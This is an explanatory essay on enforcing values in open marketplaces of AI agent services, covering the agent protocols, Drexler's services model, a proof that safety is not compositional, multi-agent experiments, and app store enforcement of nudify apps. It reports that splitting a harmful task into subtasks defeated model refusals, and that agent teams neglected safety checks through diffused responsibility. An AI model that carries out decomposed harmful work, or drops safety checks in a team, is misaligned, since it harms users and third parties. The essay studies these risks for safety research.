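# Whether values can be enforced across an open marketplace of AI services

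## What an open marketplace of AI services is, and what enforcing values in it means

An AI service is an AI system, or a component that an AI system can use, offered to people or to other AI systems for a defined kind of task, such as translating a contract or searching company accounts. In an open marketplace of AI services, anyone may become a supplier, and no single owner can set rules for every participant. Such markets began to take shape in 2025 and 2026, after AI companies published shared technical standards, called protocols, that let a program from one firm find, call and pay a program from another. The buyer can be a person or an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools.

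A firm that builds a whole AI system can test, retrain and withdraw all of it, but in an open marketplace each firm can do so only with its own part. Whether anyone can hold the whole network to any values depends on who can refuse what, and a single purchase shows most of the places where someone could refuse.

### One transaction

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop wants to know whether a parts supplier is close to bankruptcy. She asks her AI agent, which firm A makes. The agent has no access to company accounts, so it finds and hires a research service from firm B. That service buys recent filings from firm C's data service for a few cents a query, and pays through a payment service run by firm D. A minute later the shop owner has a two-page report. She has heard of firm A but probably not of the other three.

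The agent and the research service can communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes the exchange in roughly five steps. Firm B publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that lists what its service does and how a client must authenticate. A's agent fetches the card, usually from a standard address on B's website, authenticates by one of the accepted methods and sends a message. B's service either answers at once or opens a task, which moves through defined states until it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. B's service returns the finished report as a file.

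For the filings, B's service uses a different standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and C's program is an MCP server, which means it offers tools or data to an agent. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical connection between an agent and its tools, and A2A as the horizontal connection between agents. Payment can use another standard, x402. In the version that Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* describes, the server sends its terms, the client returns a signed authorisation, and the server reports that the money has moved.

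Quite a few parties could have stopped this purchase.

| Step | Who could say no | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for a solvency check | Firm A, and the company whose model runs the agent | The request and the agent's own actions |
| The agent looks for a research service | Whoever runs the registry or directory that lists B | B's listing, sometimes its code |
| The agent sends B the task | Firm A, by not hiring; firm B, by rejecting the task | A sees B's card; B sees the message and the credentials |
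| B's service queries C's data | Firm C, by denying access | The query, seldom its purpose |
| B's service pays C | Firm D, and the card network or other payment system behind it | The amount, the parties, the authorisation |
| The report comes back | The agent or the owner, by discarding it or disputing the charge | The finished report |

Each row is an enforcement point, a place in a transaction where someone can refuse, remove, charge or penalise a service. The cloud companies that host the programs and the courts with jurisdiction over the firms add a few more. Nobody in the right-hand column sees the whole chain. A2A is designed this way. Rijo calls the remote agent opaque, meaning that the client receives its output but not its reasoning, memory or tools. If C had stolen the filings, firm A, the only company the shop owner deals with, would be among the last to find out.

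Enforcement points also differ in strength. A chokepoint is an enforcement point that a few parties control and most services cannot avoid. Payment card networks may qualify. A registry (a public catalogue of services) is a weaker enforcement point under A2A, because the specification does not define a standard registry interface and a client can fetch B's agent card directly from B's website. A service removed from a registry can keep running, though it is harder to find.

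### Who governs the protocols

The marketplace's main protocols are now hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. The Agentic AI Foundation started on 9 December 2025 with three contributions: MCP from Anthropic, an agent framework called goose from Block, and AGENTS.md from OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google announced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. A2A moved into the new foundation in August 2026.

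Agent Skills followed on 22 October 2026. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows for a particular kind of job. (A2A's Agent Cards use the same word for the tasks that a service offers.) Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms support the format, that developers have published 1 million skills, and that installations have reached nearly 280 million. Anthropic donated the standard's name, logo, code repository and web domain, but the skills themselves stay wherever their writers put them. According to Jones, in *Agent Skills*, engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as individuals, and a steering committee drawn from several companies will guide it. Anyone can use the format without joining the foundation.

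The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) describes its governance as open and vendor-neutral. No single firm owns these standards any longer, but large firms still pay for the foundation that does. Willison (2025) lists the eight founding platinum members, at $350,000, in *Agentic AI Foundation*: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Membership has since grown to 305 organisations, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), and Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) note in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that more than 2,500 people have contributed to MCP. David Soria Parra, who works at Anthropic, is a lead maintainer of both MCP and Agent Skills.

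The make-up of the committee has a limited effect on whether values are enforced. The foundation's maintainers can change what a valid tool call looks like, but they cannot stop a fraudster from using an openly licensed specification, just as the engineers who maintain the email standards cannot stop spam. They can help indirectly by making it easier for others to refuse such users, for instance by writing stronger proof of identity into a standard. Anthropic's proposed roadmap for Agent Skills includes security guidance for people who write and install skills, and a standards body can do little more than offer such guidance.

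Separate bodies govern payments. Google gave its Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and the FIDO Alliance (2026) is developing it in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. Coinbase gave its x402 standard to a dedicated body, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. x402 covers cards as well as stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency. The FIDO work is meant to establish that a user really authorised an agent to spend, and within what limits. That protects the shop owner's money from a rogue agent, but it doesn't check whether B's research is honest.

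Every step of the bicycle-shop purchase is technically possible, but it is unclear how many purchases already work this way. A2A Protocol lists more than 150 organisations as backers, yet only 5 of the 22 AI firms in Rijo's tally use it. As late as November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that AI rivals were working together on agent protocols because they were concerned that agents would be unable to communicate.

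### Closed, gated and open markets

In a closed market, one company supplies every service, as when a firm's agent delegates only to that firm's other agents. In a gated market, outsiders may supply services, but an owner decides who gets in and on what terms. Anthropic's directories of add-on software for its Claude models are gated. Under the Software Directory Policy, Anthropic staff review software when it is submitted and afterwards. Without written permission, developers may not list software that transfers money, serves advertisements or uses AI to generate images, video or audio, with an exception for design tools in the case of AI-generated media. The policy would exclude firm D's payment service from the directory, but firm B would still be able to use the service because it can call it directly.

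The official MCP Registry is among the more open marketplaces. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes it as a central place where server operators publish self-reported information, users flag bad entries, and maintainers remove them afterwards. According to Model Context Protocol's registry documentation, publishers must prove that they control the name they publish under, but the registry leaves code scanning to others. Other companies build stricter catalogues on top of the registry.

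So the gated and the open market are often layers of the same system, but they raise different questions. One is how well the owner of a gated directory checks what comes in. The other is what happens, in the open layer underneath, to suppliers who fail everyone's checks and keep trading.

### Services as a route to safety

The idea that advanced AI might arrive as a market of services is older than the protocols. In January 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length technical report. Most writing on the subject at the time pictured superintelligence as a single agent in pursuit of a goal. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead: general intelligence as a property of a flexible system of task-focused services, one of which is the service of developing new services. (SingularityNET, a blockchain-based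 market for AI services, was an early attempt to build something of the sort.)

Drexler thought this arrangement would be safer, for reasons relevant to an open marketplace. A service optimised for a job with bounds on time, scope and resources gains nothing by acquiring more resources. Competing providers do not form a single agent that maximises one objective. Highly capable systems can be kept from colluding if they differ in knowledge and role, if some compete to propose solutions while others compete to find the flaws, and if the critics keep no memory of earlier rounds. Finally, if services can do everything a general agent could, there is no compelling reason to build the agent.

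That last step drew the most criticism. Early critics, including Richard Ngo, Wei Dai and Scott Alexander, repeatedly worried that if a unified agent is faster or more capable than a set of services with people in the loop, competition will lead somebody to build one whether or not the world needs it. Ngo also doubted that bounded services would match a general agent at work that requires long-range planning. Drexler conceded a fair part of this in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, writing that dangerous agents of superintelligent ability might arise fairly easily even in a world of AI services, that there may be no way to prevent this, and that large language models had brought general agents closer than the report assumed. Drexler still preferred services to unitary agents, but no longer suggested that services would rule such agents out.

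Drexler's safety properties are conditions that somebody has to arrange. Inside one company, a manager can keep the critics apart from the proposers and clear their memory between rounds, but nobody has that job across firms A to D. A also cannot verify that B's "research service" is a bounded service. B could run a general agent with a long memory behind an Agent Card that describes a narrow task, and the exchange would look the same to A.

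### The patchwork hypothesis

Drexler asked whether services could replace a dangerous general agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider whether services could together become such an agent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to perform any task that humans routinely perform. Under their patchwork AGI hypothesis, this capability may first appear in a network of narrower agents with complementary skills, none of which has it alone.

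The paper's worked example resembles the bicycle-shop purchase. To produce a financial analysis, an orchestrating agent has one agent search for news and filings, a second extract the figures, and a third run code on them to find trends, then writes up the result. Together they can do a financial analysis that none of them could do alone. With thousands of agents doing many kinds of work, general competence could accumulate slowly, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. People may also supply missing pieces, such as legal standing or a physical presence, perhaps without knowing what they are part of. According to the paper, the protocols for interaction may drive general capability as much as the skills of individual agents do, and if they make connecting agents nearly effortless, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

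No experiment supports this argument, and the example shows four programs doing one job, which is far from general intelligence. One of the argument's premises has also weakened. Tomašev and colleagues pointed to the uneven abilities of individual models, most of which in 2025 could not manage software tasks longer than about three hours. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single system may reach general intelligence first. The economic premise has held up better. A frontier model is an expensive way to do most jobs, and buyers who can get a good-enough specialist model for less will keep doing so.

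A reader can doubt the paper's forecast and still accept its conclusion about oversight. Testing each agent does not show how the group behaves, and the paper describes the remaining task as "more akin to system governance than single-agent value alignment". It proposes layered safeguards, starting with the design of the market.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a marketplace of AI services is "safe" or "aligned" may mean any of these:

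- Every service is aligned, in the sense that it does what its developer and users intend and keeps to accepted norms.
- The network's outcomes are acceptable.
- Those who violate the rules are reliably caught or excluded.

None of them guarantees the others. Suppose every research service on the market buys its filings from C, and C's record for the parts supplier is a month out of date. Each service faithfully reports what it found, several hundred shops cancel their orders on the same afternoon, and a solvent supplier becomes insolvent by the end of the week. The outcome is bad even though every service is aligned, so there is no violator to exclude. The reverse happens with card payments. Everyone knows that some merchants are crooks, but people keep using cards because losses are small enough and refunds common enough.

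Reliable exclusion works only on conduct that someone has forbidden and someone can detect, and an excluded supplier may come back under another name. Still, reliable exclusion is what "enforcement" refers to, and the reason to want it is to get acceptable outcomes. Its success is measured by leakage, the share of forbidden conduct that continues despite enforcement, including conduct that moves elsewhere. No large market gets leakage to zero. How much is tolerable depends on the harm. A registry can tolerate some spam, but even one service that helps a buyer make a weapon may be unacceptable.

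It also depends on which values are at stake. A minimum rule is one that nearly every participant accepts, such as a ban on malware or fraud. A contested value is one on which reasonable participants disagree. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* makes roughly this distinction. Maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. They leave up adult content and servers with bugs or even security vulnerabilities, because the operators of downstream catalogues can decide whether to be stricter. They warn users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

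The line is not always clear. The policy counts "obscene" material as illegal content but allows adult content, and people disagree about where one ends and the other begins. It also bans hacking tools, which security professionals use every day to test their own systems. Anthropic's ban on advertising, by contrast, is clearly one company's choice, and another directory could allow advertising without wronging anyone.

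Enforcement has a different goal in each case. A parent who objects to adult content needs a catalogue that leaves it out and an agent that uses only that catalogue. The existence of other catalogues matters little to her. A ban on malware needs to hold across catalogues, because malware kept out of one will mostly move to another where the ban fails.

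## Why individually safe services can form an unsafe network

Whatever kind of rule they enforce, enforcers usually examine one service at a time. A catalogue owner checks a listing, and a developer tests a model before release. A short proof from 2026 shows that services that pass such tests can still do harm together, so an open marketplace needs more than good tests of individual services. Experiments from the same year show some of the ways groups of individually well-behaved agents go wrong.

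### A proof with three nodes

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models a system as a set of capabilities (things it can do) and a list of rules. Each rule has inputs and outputs, which are also capabilities. When the system has all of a rule's inputs, the rule fires and adds its outputs to the set. The system never loses a capability. The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the set of capabilities the system has once no rule can add more.

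The paper's running example is a trip to Paris, with twelve capabilities and eight rules. At the start, the system can parse the traveller's request and look up her profile, which includes her payment methods. Parsing the request unlocks a flight search, a hotel search and a visa check. The two searches and the profile together unlock a price comparison. The price comparison alone unlocks the hotel booking, and with the visa check it unlocks the flight booking. Two more rounds add an itinerary, insurance, local activities and a discounted bundle. The closure then contains all twelve capabilities.

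Now suppose that different agents hold the two starting capabilities, and that the traveller has forbidden both agents to book anything. The agent that parses requests can reach the searches and the visa check, but it can't compare prices without her profile, so it can't book. The agent that holds her profile can't reach anything else. Each agent would pass a test for forbidden bookings on its own, but together they can book the flight and the hotel.

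The proof uses a minimal version of the same example. Let F be the set of forbidden capabilities, and call a set A safe if cl(A) contains no member of F. Suppose there are three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f.

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, so an agent with only u₁ is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so an agent with only u₂ is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the pair is unsafe.

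The joint rule is essential because if every rule had a single input, anything the pair could reach would trace back along a chain to one starting capability, and the agent with that capability could have reached it alone. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple, and that security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions combine into a dangerous one. The paper's contribution is to apply this idea to AI agents that people test separately and then connect.

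### What the proof leaves open

The theorem shows that safe agents can be unsafe in combination, but not how often this happens. To find out how common joint rules are, Spera examined 900 recorded tool sequences from two public datasets. Of these, 42.6% contained at least one joint dependency, meaning a step that needed two or more inputs at once, as the price comparison does. The figure doesn't measure how often anything went wrong, and it is provisional because an automatic rule identified the dependencies in one of the datasets and a replication on two more is still pending.

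The model assumes that agents pool everything they can do. Real agents can refuse to cooperate, so the closure is an upper limit on what a group will do, provided that the list of rules is complete. A missing rule can make a dangerous group look safe. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real attack in which agents did pool their abilities, using exploits that other agents had shared on a message board.

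### How much anyone can check

A computer can test one group quickly by pooling the members' capabilities and computing the closure, which takes time proportional to the size of the rule list. But as the number of services grows, there are soon too many groups to test them all. Twenty services can form about a million groups, and a hundred can form about 10³⁰.

It doesn't always help to look only for the smallest dangerous groups, those that become safe if any member leaves. If a forbidden result needs twenty ingredients, and two services supply each ingredient, there are 2²⁰ such groups, again about a million. (Spera also claims that recognising one of these groups is coNP-complete, which would make even that step intractable in general. This appears to be a mistake. One can test the group, then retest it with each member removed in turn, which is fast.)

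Adding capabilities never shrinks a closure, so if a group of services is safe, every smaller group drawn from it is also safe. The owner of a catalogue of a hundred services can therefore pool them all and compute a single closure. If it contains nothing forbidden, every combination in the catalogue is safe. If it contains something forbidden, the owner learns only that at least one combination is dangerous. The owner could then check each team a customer is about to assemble, or check all 166,750 groups of up to three services, which would leave larger groups uncertified.

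Such a certificate covers only the services and rules on the list. The owner of a gated catalogue can at least try to write that list, but nobody has one for an open marketplace, where new suppliers arrive every day and an Agent Card describes only what its publisher chose to disclose. Even with a complete list, a pooled check of the whole marketplace would almost certainly fail, because the suppliers together sell the ingredients for nearly anything.

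### Splitting a job can hide its purpose

In Spera's model, a group becomes dangerous because it can do more than its members, but a group can also become dangerous because each member has less information. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 computer tasks in which the user's instruction is innocent and the danger lies in the surroundings or the result. In one, an email asks the user to run an attached script, which is malware.

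Working alone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out the harmful action in 73.0% of the tasks. In the CoAct-1 framework, one model plans the job and hands out subtasks, and another operates the screen. There, the rate rose to 92.7% with GPT-5 planning and Sonnet operating the screen, and to about 91% with Sonnet in both roles.

In those figures, a task counted as harmful if harm occurred in any of three runs, so the rates for a single run would be lower. CoAct-1 could also take up to 25 steps per task, compared with 15 for the lone agent, so it had longer to finish what it started.

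A second experiment avoids the difference in framework. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused when alone and had never refused inside CoAct-1. They gave these to Sonnet alone again, with either the original instruction or the planner's subtasks joined together. The rate of harmful completions was 27.9% with the original instruction and 79.1% with the subtasks. Because they chose tasks that had already shown the problem, the size of the increase doesn't generalize to other tasks, but the result does show that splitting a task can prevent a refusal. Asking Sonnet to infer the user's goal from the subtasks didn't help, and the rate was 86.1% when it acted on the goal it had inferred.

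The planner also refused more often when it had to assign work in larger pieces. Of 80 tasks with the same total number of steps, it refused 5 when it had to hand out work two steps at a time and 15 when it had to describe the whole job at once. A planner is more likely to reconsider when writing "Log in to the bank and transfer the funds" than when writing "type the username."

Firms in an open marketplace sell work in pieces. In the bicycle-shop purchase, firm C sees a query for company filings and seldom learns what it is for. A supplier in C's position may intend to refuse harmful work but never see enough of a job to recognise that it is harmful.

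### Nobody's job

Agents can also see a problem and leave it to another agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the finished software showed which goal the agents had put first. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent split it among eight coding agents that all ran on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

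With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's software. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 5 or less for two weaker models. Stronger models had larger gaps on this task, but that pattern didn't hold on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a model's teams will behave on a new task from how the model behaves alone or how its teams behave on another task.

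Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own modules. Compared with lone agents, teams less often ran the finished system on real data, less often discovered that it was missing sick patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they found it. The lone agent's advantage averaged 24 points across all five models, but fell to 4 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for those three behaviours. The explanation fits the news task less well, because there the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. These failures did not require any agent to cheat, although agents can also pick up cheating from one another.

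Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable on the news task. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the detection rate to 32 points above the ordinary team's and slightly above the lone agent's. On the news task, it brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of the lone agent.

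But all nine agents worked for the same employer in the same folder. In an open marketplace, firm A can't appoint a safety lead with authority to rewrite firm B's code.

### One agent per user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, come closer to marketplace conditions because each agent works for a different person. They built 77 scenarios in which several users together want more of something than is available, and ran them with up to five Claude, GPT and Qwen models. Either a single coordinator acted for all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.

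| What the users share | What counts as success | Coordinator | Separate agents | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, against the best possible | 64% | 30% | An extra agent, told to rank jobs by value, that directs the others |
| A software release queue | Value of merged changes, against the best possible | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
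| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Stricter instructions about booking |
| A group order or booking | One user's special request honoured | About twice the separate agents' rate | – | Software that blocks payment while messages are unread |

The failures varied, as did the remedies. In the budget scenarios, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever did fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often put an urgent patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the group orders, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent that ended up paying, but that agent had the message in front of it when it paid in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

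A remedy that helped in one setting could be useless in another. Having a leader improved the budget results at every group size, but letting only a leader pay made little difference in the group orders. Of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed there, 47.4% succeeded with this restriction, compared with 45.5% when the researchers simply ran them again. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%. In the clinic and the release queue, Opus 5's separate agents outperformed the coordinator with the best remedies, reaching 95% and 97%.

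Most of these failures, like that of the shops that all acted on the same stale record, broke no rule, so there was no violator to exclude. Some could still be serious. Nine of the group-order scenarios involved safety, such as one in which a user must eat early because of a medication schedule, and the coordinator did better on those too.

### Does structure matter more than alignment?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from results like these. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, they argue that a group's interaction topology determines its safety. The topology is who sees whose output, in what order, and how the results are combined. In their view, better-aligned or larger models change the strength of the failures but not their kind.

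Bajaj and colleagues had four agents with fixed roles (regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate) consider 5,760 made-up loan applications. When the agents spoke in turn, each reading what the earlier ones had written, their order changed the approval rate. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the rate ranged from 67% to above 95%. With 70-billion-parameter models, the order still changed it by 14 percentage points or more. The paper gives wider ranges in another passage, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Bajaj and colleagues argue that misaligned components can't explain the differences, since the agents and applications stayed the same.

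That is a fair argument that structure matters, but it doesn't establish that structure matters more than alignment, because the experiment never varied alignment. It did vary the model, and that made a considerable difference. When the four agents voted separately and a fifth acted as judge, the small model approved about 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores. In the same arrangement, the 70-billion-parameter model approved 75% of low-credit applicants and 90% of high-credit ones. Bajaj and colleagues also report that large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time, which they interpret as deference to whichever agent spoke first. Some of that agreement may just be four copies of one model reaching the same view.

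Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a better test, which varied both structure and model. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they compared lone agents with simulated consultancies and software teams on 12 tasks that set profit against ethics. They sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with different hierarchies, roles and lines of communication. They found that the share of agents told to ignore ethics affected the ethics scores, but structure made little difference.

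Then they replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap between lone agents and organisations shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting, and from 0.15 to 0.01 on an earlier version of the sepsis task. On the news task the gap stayed at 0.14, but lone agents and organisations both improved by 0.21, so organisations using Opus 4.5 scored better than a lone Opus 4.1 agent. The newer model helped in all three settings, and in two of them it closed most of the gap that one might have tried to close with a better organisational structure.

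The gain was not dependable. Srinivasan and a somewhat different team of colleagues found gaps of 35 points or more on the sepsis task with three later, more capable models, so developers can't count on the next model to solve the problem.

The remedies that worked don't fit the strong position well either. Srinivasan and colleagues tried three kinds of review that changed the topology by changing who looked at whose work, and none reliably helped. The safety lead was one of the same eight coders, given wider responsibility and the authority to act on it. In the clinic, new instructions were enough. The block on unread messages is the strongest example in favour of topology, because it controls when an agent may act and what it must have seen first. But the agent still has to honour a request once it has read it, just as a safety lead has to care about missed patients. Good structure gives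 well-disposed agents the information and standing to act well, and this may sometimes let a group of imperfect agents outperform its members, but there is no evidence here that structure can replace the disposition to act well.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to real marketplaces. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted firms in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulations, many of which use Claude models.

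Reid and colleagues also point out that the available remedies depend on who governs the agents. An organisation that runs all of them can appoint a safety lead. On a shared platform, where several organisations accept common rules, the operator can block a payment until an agent has read its messages. In an open environment, no one can do either for the whole group. A firm there can tell its suppliers what a job is for and decline to hire the ones it doesn't trust.

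## How app stores enforce rules, and what gets through

Most phone owners rely on Apple or Google to vet software suppliers. The two companies' app stores are the largest gated markets for software, and both have operated since 2008 with large budgets and a good deal of control over the phones. An open marketplace of AI services has no owner with that money or control, so it will probably struggle to do better than the app stores by vetting listings alone.

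### From registration to removal

A developer starts by opening an account, which costs $99 a year at Apple and a one-time $25 at Google. Both companies check the developer's identity. The fees are too small to deter a serious criminal, but the account ties each app to someone the store can ban.

When a developer submits an app, software scans it for malware and forbidden behaviour, and human reviewers look at what the software flags or can't judge. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and rechecks apps after publication. A developer whose app fails can fix it and resubmit, or appeal. Appeals against Apple's decisions go to the company's own App Review Board.

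After listing an app, the store depends partly on complaints from users, journalists and governments to find violations. It can warn the developer, demand changes, remove the app or close the account. The developer can appeal again, but the appeal goes to the company that made the decision.

A weakness of this process is that reviewers approve the app as it stands on one day. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities and then changed to commit fraud. This problem is especially severe for remote AI services, because the whole service runs on the supplier's computers and the supplier can change it at any time.

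App stores can enforce their rules because they control installation. An iPhone runs only software with a digital signature that traces back to Apple, and in most countries ordinary users can get such software only from the App Store, so they can't install an app that Apple rejects. Removing an app from the store usually leaves existing copies working, but Apple can also stop them from opening by revoking the developer's certificate. In January 2019, it revoked Facebook's certificate for staff apps after Facebook used it to give the public an app that collected their data. Facebook's internal iPhone apps stopped working until Apple restored the certificate.

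Android phones accept apps from other sources, but Google's Play Protect software scans those as well and can block them. Neither Apple nor Google has similar control over the web, so a service that both stores ban can still operate as a website.

### What the stores catch

Each year Apple and Google publish figures on what they stopped. These are for 2025:

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | Over 9.1 million | – |
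| Stopped before listing | Over 2 million submissions | Over 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,000 | Over 80,000 |
| Developer sign-ups refused | Over 138,000 | – |

Apple rejected about 22% of submissions. Its reasons included privacy violations (over 443,000 submissions), spam, copying or misleading users (over 371,000) and hidden features (over 22,000). The two columns are not directly comparable, because one app can account for several submissions.

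We can't calculate the leakage rate from these figures. If a store stops C forbidden apps and misses M, leakage is M/(C + M), and the annual reports give at best a rough idea of C. Suppose all 2 million of Apple's rejections were of forbidden apps. Apple would publish the same number whether reviewers missed another 20,000, which would make leakage about 1%, or another 2 million, which would make it 50%.

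Trends are also hard to interpret. Google blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025, a fall of about a quarter. The number of developer accounts it banned fell from 333,000 in 2023 to 158,000 in 2024 and just over 80,000 in 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Google says its defences discourage bad developers from trying. That may be right, but the count would also fall if Google's reviewers had become worse at spotting bad apps, or if the developers had moved elsewhere. Play Protect found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025.

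Apple's figures on customer accounts are more informative because they cover both the fraudulent accounts it blocked at sign-up and those it closed later. heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers* compares them with the previous year's. Apple stopped 1.1 billion attempts to open fraudulent accounts, up from 711 million, and closed 40.4 million existing accounts for fraud and abuse, down from about 130 million. Better screening at sign-up would produce this pattern, but so would less effort to find the fraudulent accounts that got through.

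An outsider can learn more by downloading listed apps and testing them. A random sample gives an estimate of the share of listed apps that break a rule, and from that an estimate of M. Calculating leakage also requires the number of apps the store rejected under the same rule, and Apple and Google's annual reports don't break rejections down that finely. Independent studies can therefore show how common violations are in some part of a store, or how easy they are to find, but not what fraction of attempts succeed.

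### Nudify apps

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. Google's rules specifically ban apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing". Until October 2026, Apple relied on its broader ban on overtly sexual material and anything "just plain creepy".

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, searched Google Play and Apple's App Store for apps that can digitally undress people in photos, and tested them on AI-generated pictures of fictitious women. *Broken Promises*, the group's report, lists 55 on Google Play and 47 in the App Store, including 38 that were in both. The apps had 705 million downloads in total, but many were general photo or video editors, so most users may never have used them to undress anyone. After receiving the list, Google removed 31 of the apps and Apple, by its own count, removed 28.

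The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) searched again that spring, this time with a fixed procedure. It typed seven terms into each store, including "nudify", "face swap" and "adult AI", and tested the top ten results. *Dangerous by Design* reports that 18 of the 46 different apps from Apple's store (39%) and 20 of the 49 from Google's (41%) could undress a woman in a photograph. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement, sold by Apple, for such an app. TTP also found 31 nudify apps with age ratings that allowed minors to use them. Apple removed 15 apps after this report, and Google removed seven.

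The 40% figure covers results for "nudify" and similar searches, not the whole store. The test does show that someone who wanted a nudify app could find one within minutes, which matters more to the person in the photograph than the store-wide rate. A working paper from Cornell and Georgetown comes closer to a rate for a whole category. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*, the researchers tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. They could make nonconsensual nudes with 109 of them, another 16 refused only some of their attempts, and the remaining 30 refused every time.

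Some of TTP's count depends on its definition of a violation, which also covers putting a clothed woman in a bikini. One developer replied that swimwear isn't sexual content "under any standard definition". A lawyer for another developer said Google had investigated that developer's app after the January report and found it fully compliant. Banning fake bikini pictures is more contested than banning fake nudes of real people, which is close to a minimum rule.

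Complaints did change the apps that TTP had named. When it retested two of the January apps, DreamFace and RemakeFace, they produced only bikini pictures and no longer made nudes. But fixing or removing one app does little to stop others. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 more apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple then removed several of them (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). In October Apple added an explicit ban to its guidelines, covering nudify apps that pose as photo editors. A few weeks later *Wired* reported on a network of more than 400 apps that could be used to make deepfakes. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, recounts both events and points out that Apple's rules already prohibited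 these apps. She directs campaigns for UltraViolet, an advocacy group that wants state attorneys general to act against the stores.

TTP suggests that the stores may enforce their rules laxly because they take up to 30% of in-app purchases. Reviewers may also miss the problem. An image editor with a capable AI model behind it can usually make nudes unless somebody prevents it, and a reviewer who checks only that the editor works and contains no malware won't notice. Eric Zeng, a co-author of the face-swap paper, told Indicator that nobody had designed the underlying models to avoid this use, and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. Apple and Google could have found the problem themselves, since TTP found it using only the stores' own search boxes and, in most cases, the apps' free features.

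### Privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to publish a privacy label, a short standard list of the data an app collects and why. Apple states that it has not verified the labels. Researchers can check a label by running the app and recording what it sends over the internet.

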